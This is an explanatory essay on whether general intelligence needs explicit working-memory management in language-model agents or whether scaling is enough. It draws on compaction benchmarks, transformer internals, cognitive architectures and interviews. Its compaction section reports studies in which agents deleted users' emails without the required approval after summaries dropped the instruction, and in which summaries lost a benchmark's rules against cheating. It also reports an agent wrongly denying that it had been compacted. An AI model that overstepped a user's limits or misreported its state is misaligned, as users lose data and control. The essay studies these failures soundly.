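# Does General Intelligence Need an Explicit Ability to Manage Working Memory, or Will Scaling Models Be Enough?

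## What working memory, managing it and scaling mean

Working memory is the information that a mind or a machine keeps available for its current task, together with the operations it performs on that information. Managing working memory means deciding what to keep, compress, store elsewhere, retrieve and discard during the task. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do some of this themselves, and the software around them does much of the rest. Researchers disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match a well-educated adult across the full range of cognitive tasks, requires a separate ability to manage working memory. Some expect larger and better-trained models to make one unnecessary. Others think it is necessary but differ on what it would have to be.

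Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and the owner asks an AI agent to fix the fault. The agent is a language model that works in a loop, running a command, reading the result and choosing the next step. The harness, the software around the model, supplies its tools, assembles its context and stores its notes. The owner adds one rule, which is that the agent must not touch the live payments database without asking. The agent then reads source code, server logs and test results and writes out its reasoning, which comes to three million tokens in all (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its context window, the most text the model can take into account at once, holds one million tokens.

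Both numbers are plausible. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which input can fill at most 922,000. For job length, *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding model that averages eight million tokens and 154 turns per problem. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the total probably counts the same text again each time the harness resends it to the model.

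### What the agent must keep, shorten, fetch and drop

Late in the job, about two thirds of what the agent has seen no longer fits in the context window and must be kept elsewhere or dropped. The owner's request, the rule about the database and the name of the one test that reproduces the double charge have to stay word for word. Other material can be shortened. The agent spent 200,000 tokens on the theory that a cache was serving old orders, but it only needs to keep the finding that the fault persists with the cache switched off. The server log is too long to keep in the window and too detailed to summarise, so the agent saves it to a file and retrieves forty lines when its first repair fails and the exact order of two requests starts to matter. The old text of the payment function should be deleted, since it describes code that no longer exists.

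Engineers use "compaction" to mean replacing part of the context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. If the summary leaves out the line about the cache, the agent tests the cache again. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this damage on 200 tasks that a fixed agent had solved in all three attempts. It interrupts a successful run, has a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and lets the agent continue with only as many further actions as the original run had needed. Success fell to 56.7% on average across twelve compressing models, and to 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5. When information was missing, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of actions. With a higher limit on actions, it might only have been slower.

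A summary that leaves nothing out can also mislead by stating a guess as a fact. For example, "the retry code may be sending the charge twice" becomes "the retry code sends the charge twice", and the agent repairs the retry code and stops. Chen and colleagues also found this pattern, in which tentative evidence was treated as a conclusion and the run ended early.

Losing the owner's rule does a different kind of harm, because the agent keeps working and the work looks fine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. That agent ran on a fairly small open model, gpt-oss-120b. Salle, Bhatnagar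 and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, saw similar losses with frontier models. In a test that asks agents to rebuild a program from scratch, the first summary already left out about one of the task's three rules against cheating. Their explanation is that an agent can re-read its files, but a rule from the opening message exists only in the context.

Files can preserve much of an agent's progress. When Chen and colleagues interrupted coding tasks three quarters of the way through and withheld the history, the agent still finished 71.9% of them from the half-repaired code, compared with 15.6% from the untouched original. Adding a summary raised the figure to 86.1%. The agent cannot tell from the code alone which decisions came earlier, which alternatives failed and what remains to do. Web research leaves much less on disk, and in those tasks the success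 rate after compaction fell from 52.9% to 34.6% as the interruption came later.

Fetching can also fail. Salle and colleagues tried saving the whole context to a file before each compaction and noting the file's location in the summary. Scores did not improve, and on one benchmark the older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. Either the agents seldom needed what the summary had left out, or they did not look for it in the file.

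The old payment function is still in the context window beside the new one. Context rot is the fall in a model's accuracy as its context grows, even when the needed information is present. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dead hypotheses and long tool outputs contribute to it by distracting the model. Clearing the context at the wrong moment can also cause errors. Li and colleagues describe a web search for the name of a mushroom in which summaries at fixed intervals erased four facts the agent had already verified. The agent guessed "Morel Mushroom" instead of the correct answer, "Medusa mushroom".

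### Capacity, manipulation and control

The term "working memory" comes from psychology. *Working memory* (Baddeley, 1992) defines it as a brain system for the "temporary storage and manipulation" of the information needed for reasoning, learning and understanding language. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the best-known model in 1974. In their experiments, people held irrelevant material in mind while they reasoned, read prose or learned word lists. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) reports that a small load impaired performance little or not at all, and that even a load that filled short-term memory impaired it only moderately. Baddeley and Hitch inferred that short-term storage was one part of a larger system that also included a central executive, a limited supply of attention that directs what the stores hold and what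 happens to it.

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, put the limit of working memory at about four chunks on average. A chunk is anything a person already knows as a unit. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a string of letters is easier to recall when it contains "USA" or "BBC". A limit of four chunks therefore can't be compared directly with a context window of a million tokens.

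Capacity, manipulation and control can vary separately. Capacity is how much a system can hold, manipulation is what it works out from the contents, and control is the choice of what enters, stays and leaves. Hitch and colleagues describe experiments in which people saw a series of coloured shapes and learned that remembering the item at one position would earn a bigger reward. They remembered that item better and the others worse, but the total they remembered stayed the same, so control had changed how they used their capacity without increasing it.

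*Working Memory and Attention* (Oberauer, 2019) divides control of working memory into filtering sensory input, retrieving selectively from long-term memory, and removing what is no longer relevant. Human control is limited. People can quickly replace a whole list in working memory, but after they had memorised six words, Oberauer found no sign that they forgot the second, third and fifth when told they could. Psychologists count working memory among the executive functions, the abilities that direct thought, along with resisting automatic responses and switching between rules.

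For the debugging agent, capacity is the million-token context window. Manipulation is working out from two log entries that the second charge went out before the first was confirmed, and control is deciding to move the log to a file. A three-million-token window would increase capacity but would not necessarily improve manipulation or control. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the window as a "working memory" for the model, but the phrase refers only to storage.

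### Where a transformer can hold information

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, produces text one token at a time. It can hold information in its weights, the activations of a single step, the KV cache, its written reasoning and external files.

The weights are numbers set during training. They hold what the model learned before it saw the shop's code, including programming languages, how payment systems usually work, and the common causes of duplicate requests. In ordinary use they stay fixed, so nothing the agent discovers during the job changes them. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental exceptions such as Titans, which keeps adjusting some of its weights while it runs.

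Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes to produce one token. The network computes new activations at every step and uses them to manipulate information, such as by comparing two timestamps. Because it has a fixed number of layers, it can perform only a limited chain of operations in one step. Anything that does not reach the cache or the output is lost before the next step.

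The KV cache is the set of stored intermediate results that the model consults when it produces the next token. For every token in the context, each attention layer keeps a key, which works like an address label, and a value, the content behind the label. At step t the layer forms a query q, compares it with all the keys so far and takes a weighted average of the values:

outputₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

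Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the sums run over every token up to t. The weights aₜᵢ are positive and add up to one. The model can therefore give the old payment function almost no weight, but it has no operation to delete it or overwrite it with the new version. In a standard transformer, the cache only grows. The harness can cut text from the context, but the machine must then normally recompute the cache for everything after the cut.

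Written reasoning takes up room in the same window. The model can write down an intermediate result and build on it thousands of steps later, so it isn't limited to what it can compute in one step. It can also add a correction after an earlier mistake, but the mistake stays in the window. Not every system keeps all reasoning in view by default; OpenAI, for example, lists "persisted reasoning" as a separate feature from compaction. Keeping old reasoning matters more for some models than for others. When Salle and colleagues removed it before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing published research, fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's score did not fall.

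Files are stored outside the model. They can hold far more than the context window, the agent can edit or delete them, and they remain after the session ends. For this job they include the shop's code, which contains each repair as soon as the agent makes it. But a file affects the next token only after a tool copies its contents into the window. A developer guide from Anthropic recommends clearing old tool results for bulky documents, compaction for long conversations, and a memory tool for knowledge that must survive between sessions.

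### What scaling can mean

Scaling means improving a model by increasing something, which Zhoubian and colleagues take to be parameters (the model's weights), training data and compute (the amount of calculation). More of these might help the debugging agent make a better first guess, so that it solves the case in 600,000 tokens and never fills its window. They might also help it write better summaries, but they do not in themselves make the window longer.

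Context length can be scaled separately. With a window of three million tokens, the whole job would fit and the agent would never have to discard anything, but it would still have to find the two log entries that matter. Scaling can also mean using more computation when the agent runs, so that it can reason for longer before each step or try several repairs in parallel. Longer reasoning adds tokens, so the agent reaches the context limit sooner unless the window is also lengthened.

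Scaling a model and teaching it a skill can overlap. Salle and colleagues mention that the software company Cursor has its Composer model summarise its own context during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for success. Doing more of this training uses more compute and also gives the model more practice at managing memory. Someone who says that scaling will be enough may or may not count such training as scaling.

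### What "explicit ability" and "requires" can mean

An explicit ability could be a built-in memory mechanism, a part of the architecture that stores, updates or erases information. For example, Gated DeltaNet-2, a design that Zhoubian and colleagues survey, keeps a running state of fixed size instead of a growing cache and has separate operations for erasing and writing. They classify it as implicit memory because they reserve "explicit" for storage that a model can address separately from its ordinary computation, but both kinds are built in.

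The ability to manage working memory could also be a skill that an ordinary model learns and uses through tools. For example, an agent notices that it has located a fault, calls for a compaction, writes the summary and continues from it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to do this after finding that the untrained model rarely compacted before it had to, even with instructions on when to do so. Li and colleagues partly achieved this without training by having the harness prompt the model at intervals to check whether it met written conditions for compacting.

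The ability may also be a fixed rule in the harness. According to Salle and colleagues, most coding agents use a rule that applies when the context reaches some fraction of the window, usually 90 to 95%. The harness then has a model summarise the context, discards it and starts a new one. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, built such a rule as a second program that pauses the agent, reads out its memory, has another model summarise it, writes the result back and lets the agent resume. When asked afterwards whether it had been through a compaction, the agent said it had not, although the summary was in its window. It answered correctly once the harness gave it the number of compactions. The rule determines only when compaction happens, so the quality of the summary still depends on a model.

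"Requires" also has stronger and weaker readings. On the strongest, nothing could be generally intelligent without an explicit ability to manage working memory. A single counterexample would refute that, even if it were only possible in principle. A machine with unlimited storage and time seems to be a candidate, because it could keep all three million tokens, re-read every one before each step and never choose what to drop.

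A weaker claim covers only systems with limited memory and time, which include people and every machine anyone can build. Such a system has to select which information to use, but it may or may not need a distinct ability to do so. Attention already gives some tokens more weight than others, and a model might learn to select well without a separate part or tool for it.

The weakest claim is the practical one that today's models fail at long tasks without an explicit ability to manage working memory. Experiments can test this directly, but the next model can overturn their results. The results also depend on what one measures. Salle and colleagues varied the point at which compaction starts from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and found no measurable effect on the scores of two models with million-token windows, even though summaries in the same study were losing rules.

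One of the four views in this debate depends on long-term learning, also called continual learning, which means keeping new knowledge and skills across tasks and sessions. Without it, the agent that repaired the shop's payments in March can't use what it learned when a similar fault appears in April, unless someone saved its notes.

| View | "Explicit ability": readings it accepts | "Requires": readings it accepts |
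|---|---|---|
| Scaling will be enough | A skill that comes with general training; a harness rule as a stopgap | Today's models in practice, at most |
| Memory needs its own mechanism | A built-in memory mechanism | Any system with limited resources |
| Managing memory is a skill to teach | A learned skill exercised through tools | Today's models in practice; in stronger versions, any system with limited resources |
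| The missing ability is long-term learning | Any of the three as an aid within a task, none as the missing piece | Today's models in practice; it keeps its stronger claims for long-term learning |

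## The case that scaling will be enough

The argument for scaling has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Over time, general methods that use more computation beat structure that people design by hand.
2. Making context windows much longer is an engineering problem and doesn't need a new idea.
3. A model that can learn from everything in a long context already does the work of managing memory.
4. Therefore general intelligence needs no separate ability to manage working memory.

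Premise 1 comes from an essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Premises 2 and 3 come from an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Neither states the conclusion in these words. Premises 2 and 3 would support it by themselves if both were true, and the history in Sutton's essay gives a reason to expect that they will turn out true.

### What the bitter lesson rules out

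In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern that recurred over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helped until a simpler method that used far more computation overtook it. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what people understand about chess. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play had similar success in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who treat the amount they have as fixed can improve a program only by adding knowledge, which tends to make the program harder to scale later.

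Some ways of managing memory are obvious candidates to be superseded in the same way, such as a harness rule that compacts the context at 90% of the window or a checklist of what an agent should write in its notes. A copy of Baddeley and Hitch's central executive would be another, since Sutton specifically criticizes researchers who made systems work the way they thought their own minds worked.

But he accepts some built-in structure. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, a human-designed operation that applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. He objects to building in the contents of minds, such as ways of thinking about space or objects, and would build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such contents. A memory store that a model learns when to write to and when to erase seems to be a meta-method, because people supply the store and training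 determines what goes into it. The transformer is already an example. People designed attention and the KV cache, and the design has scaled very well. The essay is therefore evidence against hand-written memory policies, but it leaves open whether a model needs a better store.

Sutton doesn't think language models are enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview, he says they make up roughly a quarter of intelligence and that he wants agents that keep learning from their own experience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has also interviewed Sutton, reads the essay as favouring whatever technique makes the best use of computation. Language models do badly by that standard, because they use most of their computation after deployment, when they learn nothing.

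A more encouraging precedent for the scaling view is a change of mind by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. He long thought that an AI system would need an explicit model of the other agents around it, but in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* he explains that language models develop an understanding of other agents implicitly as they grow. He wasn't talking about memory, but many people now make a similar argument that AI needs an explicit ability to manage it.

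### Longer contexts as an engineering problem

Amodei has held a view much like the one in Sutton's essay since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He recalls that it listed seven things that matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two matters of numerical stability. Neither memory nor context length is on the list.

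In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei how models would learn on the job. One of Amodei's answers was to make the context longer. Patel pointed out that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo but had stayed in roughly the same range since, and that people report worse performance when a model has to consider a very long context. He asked why anyone should expect windows of 10 or 100 million tokens, which he thought six months of experience might require.

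Amodei replied that this was an "engineering and inference problem" rather than a research problem. To serve a long context, a company has to store the whole KV cache, which takes up a lot of memory on its chips and has to be moved around. The fall in performance had a separate explanation, which was that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when a company offers it with a longer window. A model whose training examples stopped at 100,000 tokens, for instance, has never had to find a fact 800,000 tokens back.

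Amodei qualified this explanation with a "maybe", but experiments can check it. If he is right, the degradation should disappear once companies train models at the lengths they serve, which can be checked against the long-context scores of newer models. Patel also raised a difficulty that neither of them pursued, which is that with a fixed amount of compute, longer training examples mean fewer of them. Attention also takes more compute as the context grows. The engineering problem can therefore be solvable in principle and still require too much compute at the length a job needs. The context window of GPT-6 Astra, which came out later in 2026, is still about the length Amodei discussed in February.

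### Whether a long context can replace managing memory

Amodei thinks models have two substitutes for learning on the job. The first is the knowledge they gain in training, which is already far broader than any person's. The second is learning from what is in their context, which he describes as a little weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job. He argues that a million tokens is a lot, because a person would need days or weeks to read a million words.

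The arithmetic is about right. At 250 words a minute, a million words take 67 hours to read, or more than eight working days. Six months of full-time reading comes to about 15 million words, which is in the range Patel mentioned, not counting video. But agents get through text much faster than people do, so a window that holds more than a week of a person's reading would hold only a third of the shop agent's job.

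There is still a good argument for keeping everything in view, because an agent that discards material has to guess what it will need later. With the whole history available, it can choose when the need arises, as it did with the shop's server log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* similarly argues that it is hard to know which tokens future steps will need, so compaction and trimming can permanently lose useful text unless the original is stored. Anthropic's engineers, however, keep the complete log outside the context window, and the harness can fetch sections when the model needs them. The agent then doesn't have to guess in advance what to keep, but something still has to decide what to fetch.

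Patel's main objection was that his video editors learn over many months what his audience likes, what he likes and which trade-offs he prefers. Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable model with control of a computer could find this out by looking at earlier interviews, reading the reactions online, studying the history of edits, and asking Patel and his staff questions. He thought the main obstacle was that models did not yet use computers reliably enough. Scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a little over a year.

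Patel didn't think computer use was the obstacle, because picking the best clips from a transcript involves only text. He said models did this at about seven out of ten, and he had no ongoing way to help them improve as he could with an employee. Amodei replied that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that the model hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory, which he doubted many other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his own view. If a model can read the codebase and learn what a new employee needs six months to learn, then learning within the context window can replace those six months on the job.

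Amodei's reply is convincing about programming, but it doesn't settle the case of the video editor, because much of what an editor knows about Patel's taste may never have been written down. A model could ask him, as Amodei suggests, but it would then have to manage its memory of the answers, even if it kept them in ordinary files. It would have to record them, revise them when Patel changed his mind and find the right ones for the next episode.

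Reading everything also requires that everything fit in the context window. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had carried out a migration across a 50-million-line codebase at the payments company Stripe in a day. Even at one token per line, that code would fill a million-token window fifty times, so the model or its harness must have worked through it in parts. The migration is impressive evidence of what a general model can do with a large job, but it doesn't show that a long context makes selection unnecessary.

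Amodei said that broad knowledge and learning in context "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners. That is a higher bar than matching a well-educated adult. He added that he didn't know for sure and that there might be gaps, and Anthropic is also working on continual learning.

### Aids that better models stopped needing

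Sutton's history also suggests that the tools and prompts engineers put around models today should become unnecessary as models improve, as many already have.

Chain-of-thought prompting, telling a model to think step by step before it answers, is a well-known example. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested it on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each one 25 times per condition. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score by 13.5 points and Claude Sonnet 3.5's by 11.7. It did very little for models trained to reason. Two OpenAI models gained about 3 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3, while answers took 20 to 80% longer.

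The chain-of-thought prompt lost most of its value because models had started to write out their working without it, though the working itself still helped. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared the prompt with two kinds of direct answer. For one, they only asked for the answer alone. For the other, they forced a direct answer by writing its opening words and stopping the model at most 16 tokens later. On 398 competition mathematics questions, the prompt raised the score of Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off, by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. When asked for the answer alone, the model had still replied at length 79% of the time, usually with working.

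This result matters here because the steps a model writes out also serve as memory. After training, the model no longer had to be asked to write them, but it still needed them.

Engineers have also dropped some memory aids as models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as its context ran low, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets, in which a fresh agent takes over with an empty context window and a handover note. In a post on building long-running applications, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early and that an engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed a rule that divided the work into sprints, and the model then built a browser-based music program, working coherently for more than two hours. The system still used automatic compaction throughout.

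Better models also got more out of compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Those scores also reflect better searching, so they don't isolate memory. But a larger compaction budget helped the newer models more, when it should have helped them less if better models simply made compaction unnecessary.

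*mini-swe-agent* is the nearest thing to an agent with no memory management. It comes from the Princeton and Stanford team that built SWE-agent, an early coding agent. In 2024 the team put a lot of work into special tools and interfaces, but a year later it concluded that capable models no longer needed much of this. The new agent's core is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is the command line. It adds every step to the history and sends the whole history to the model each time. With Gemini 3 Pro it solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. This is good evidence that an agent can do useful work without summarising or trimming its history. However, this only works while the history fits in the model's context window, and the agent's progress is also saved in the repository it edits.

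In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Alex Zhang (2026) agrees that betting on larger networks was right for years, but he thinks current networks can do much more than people get out of them. He expects future language models to be what people now call scaffolds, including networks that call themselves recursively from inside a program. If he is right, a user might see one model with no memory aids around it, because the aids would be part of the model.

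### Claude Fable 5 and Pokémon FireRed

In Pokémon FireRed, a player explores a large map, trains creatures and wins eight badges before a final series of battles. Earlier Claude models struggled with the game even when their harness included extra tools. In its June 2026 launch announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished the game using only screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. Anthropic did not publish the harness or say whether the model kept notes.

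Most of these aids made up for poor vision, but some also helped with memory. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, describes a tool that let the model attach permanent labels to places on the map. Once it had this tool, the model no longer forgot that it had already seen the Pokémon Center. Taking away the maps therefore removed some outside help with memory.

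Fable 5 very likely relied on some notes or summaries. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu built a similar harness and ran the same model for 2,000 turns. A typical turn added about 1,000 tokens, so the run produced about two million. Hu estimates that the full game would take tens of thousands of turns, which would produce more tokens than any current context window can hold. Of the nine open-source harnesses Hu examined, only one showed the model nothing but screenshots. That harness had no memory mechanism, and its runs ended at 100 turns.

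| Aid | Anthropic's run | Replication by Hu |
|---|---|---|
| Game data as text, such as the player's coordinates | Removed | Removed |
| Maps and navigation tools | Removed | Removed |
| Notes that the model writes | Not stated | Kept, and shown to the model every turn |
| Summaries of the history | Not stated | Kept, one every 20 turns |

In the replication, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This was a single run on a Chinese fan translation, and it covered only an early part of the game.

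The model also knew the game already. In the logs, it wrote "Oak's Parcel" in its notes 141 turns before the game gave it that item, although its instructions told it not to rely on remembered knowledge. The same model and harness spent 763 turns, with several restarts, on Pokémon Crystal, which the model seemed to remember in much less detail, and never got past one early route. That route may just have been hard to see, so one failed run can't show that memory of the game made the difference. But it fits Amodei's point that knowledge from training can stand in for learning on the job. A model that knows the plot has less to find out and write down, but it loses that advantage in a game or a company that its training did not cover.

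The same launch announcement describes a test in which Anthropic's models played Slay the Spire, a deck-building game, and could keep notes in files that persisted as they played. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

In *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, Hu later tested something close to Sutton's distinction between designing the contents of a memory and letting a system work them out. Under the original rule, the model had to note its location, objective, team and lessons. Another model, Kimi K3, recorded that it had delivered the parcel, lost that line when it rewrote its notes 16 minutes later, and spent about 470 turns trying to redo the errand. Hu then removed the checklist and told the model only that it would forget whatever it left out and that it had about 1,000 tokens of space. In the next run, Kimi K3 rewrote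 its notes less than half as often, made them about three times as long, and did not repeat the finished errand. The improvement could be partly luck, because there was only one run under each rule and the starting creatures differed. Under the new rule, Kimi K3 also wrongly recorded that some roadside trees were steps it could climb, marked this as hard-won knowledge, and kept acting on it whatever the screen showed.

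## The case that memory needs its own mechanism in the architecture

Some researchers think the transformer lacks a component that larger models and longer contexts won't supply. Steve Newman, a programmer whose start-up Writely became Google Docs, made this argument in *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, a 2023 essay in his newsletter Second Thoughts. He describes thinking as a loop in which a mind selects the information it needs at that moment, processes it and starts again. Often the selection is the hard part. In one of his examples, a language model attributed a rise in a shop's December sales to an advertisement the shop ran that month. He thinks the difficulty lay in recognising that the usual December rise in sales was relevant.

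Newman thinks attention solved this problem for short-term memory, because its designers built it into the network and trained it along with everything else. He expects general intelligence to need an equally deep solution for long-term memory, which in his usage includes a project's plan, its to-do list and the work done so far. Because the shop agent needs all of these within a single job, much of his argument also applies to working memory.

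### Newman's premises three years later

Newman examined where a 2023 system could keep information about a project. The weights were fixed, and the context took in every new word, important or not, with "no mechanism for editing or removing information". When the context filled up, the oldest words dropped out first.

A vector database, which stores passages and retrieves those closest in meaning to a query, had the same fault. Newman imagined a chatbot that saves its conversation in one and has to keep a to-do list. It writes "do X" and later "X is now done", and both notes stay forever. Eventually so many notes pile up that the chatbot can't list the tasks that remain. An ordinary database would let the model delete the first note, but the model would have to know which command to issue at every moment. Newman thought that teaching it to do so across all kinds of work would take a major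 advance in training.

That advance has largely happened. Agents now keep to-do lists in text files and rewrite them, though Kimi K3's trouble with its Pokémon notes shows that they can do it badly. In an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. Newman also doubted that models could use much more than a few thousand words of context, but they now work with far more.

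Other premises still hold. A standard transformer still can't edit its KV cache, and according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no frontier model updates its weights during use. Text fetched from a file also takes as much compute to process as any other text. Newman compares this to having an assistant read your memories aloud to you, one word at a time.

His worry about memories that only accumulate also has some experimental support. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a study in which the facts changed partway through. After the change, an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. A memory in which the latest entry overrides earlier ones also scored 0.21, so a simple overwriting rule didn't fix the problem.

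Newman has softened his view without withdrawing it. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, he called it debatable whether memory was the missing piece, since ChatGPT already had a form of it, and said he didn't know what was missing. He still doubted that a context window would be enough for large projects, because people can activate, set aside and consolidate parts of their memory as needed and language models could not. In Second Thoughts' *GPT-5*, that same month, he revisited his April 2024 claim that capable agents would need fundamental advances in memory, exploration, reasoning and creative insight. He found that context windows had grown longer but that there had been no fundamental advance in memory.

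By 2026 his doubts had become more general. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, he said that AGI was still some way off, though that might now mean only five years. The main gap he pointed to was the judgement and pattern recognition of human experts. He also said he found it increasingly hard to give examples of such gaps, which made him worry he might be wrong.

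### Working memory as a separate component

The idea of a distinct working memory is much older than language models. Since the 1980s, researchers have built cognitive architectures, which are fixed sets of memories and processes meant to support every kind of thought. Researchers change the knowledge from one task to the next but keep the architecture the same.

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar, one of the best-known cognitive architectures, in the early 1980s. Its working memory holds facts about the current situation, and its long-term knowledge includes if-then rules. On each cycle, the rules that match the facts propose actions. Soar chooses one and carries it out, which changes the facts. If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar sets up a subgoal with its own portion of working memory and discards that portion once it has an answer.

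Soar also has a policy for clearing working memory. A conclusion that a rule draws directly from some facts disappears as soon as the facts do, while a change that comes from a chosen action stays until another action removes it. If the shop's debugging agent worked this way and had concluded "the cache is a suspect" from an observation that later turned out to be wrong, deleting the observation would delete the suspicion as well. Today's agents have no such mechanism for their summaries, which can record a guess as fact and leave out the evidence for it.

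ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has a tighter limit. It has a small set of buffers, and each holds one chunk at a time. Rules can respond only to what is in the buffers, so the system has to request anything else from long-term memory. Its chance of getting a stored fact depends partly on the fact's base activation:

B = ln(Σⱼ tⱼ^−d)

Here tⱼ is the time since the jth use of the fact, and d is usually 0.5. A fact that the system used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1), or about −2.3. A second use four seconds ago would raise this to ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.5. Unused facts gradually become harder to retrieve, so ACT-R never has to select which ones to forget.

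Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom set out what such systems had in common in *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), and researchers now call the result the Common Model of Cognition. In this model, perception, action and the long-term memories for facts and skills all exchange information through working memory. Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2021) used brain scans of people doing a range of tasks to compare the model with several rival arrangements of the same parts, and found that it fitted the data best.

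This is decent evidence about people but weaker evidence about machines. People can keep only a few chunks in mind, so they depend heavily on which ones get in, while a system with a million-token window may not. The cognitive architectures had the component that language models supposedly lack, yet they never came close to handling the range of tasks that language models now do.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, combined the older idea with deep learning in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One of the six modules in his proposed system is a short-term memory that stores past, present and predicted states of the world, along with how good or bad each one is for the system. A world model reads and updates this memory as it predicts the consequences of possible actions. The configurator sets up all the other modules for each task, much as Baddeley and Hitch's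 central executive directs attention. But the configurator is the least developed part of the proposal. LeCun leaves open how it would learn to break a complex task into subgoals, and choosing what to keep in mind depends on knowing the current subgoal.

### How a gate controls memory

Psychological theories of working memory had a similar gap. They included a central executive that made the decisions, but they didn't explain how it made them. In *Making Working Memory Work* (2006), Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank replaced the executive with gates that a network learns to open and close.

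A gate is useful because working memory has to protect its contents from distraction but also take in new information quickly. These two jobs conflict, and a gate lets the same memory do them at different times by blocking new input when it needs to keep its contents and accepting input when it needs to update.

In the model, groups of cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, hold information by staying active. The basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, control a separate gate for each group, so the network can update one item without disturbing the others. When "Go" cells in the basal ganglia prevail over "NoGo" cells, they briefly lift the inhibition on one group, which opens its gate and lets in new information. When the NoGo cells prevail, the gate stays closed and the group keeps the information it already holds.

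O'Reilly and Frank tested the model on a task called 1-2-AX. The network sees one symbol at a time and presses a button after each. If the last digit was 1, it should press the right button when an X comes straight after an A. If the last digit was 2, it should press right when a Y comes straight after a B. In every other case it should press left. One way to do this is to keep the digit in one slot and the previous letter in another:

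| New symbol | Held when it arrives | Correct button | Change to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Left | 1 enters the digit slot |
| A | 1 | Left | A enters the letter slot |
| X | 1 and A | Right | X replaces A |
| 2 | 1 and X | Left | 2 replaces 1 |
| A | 2 and X | Left | A replaces X |
| X | 2 and A | Left | X replaces A |
| B | 2 and X | Left | B replaces X |
| Y | 2 and B | Right | Y replaces B |

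The pair A and X appears twice and needs a different response each time, so the network has to hold the digit while the letters change. With a single gate for both slots, storing A would wipe out the 1. The network also has to clear A after using it, which it does by storing the next letter in its place. Otherwise, in the sequence 1, A, X, X, it would mistake the last X for a target. Later versions of the model add an output gate, which controls when an item in memory can affect behaviour.

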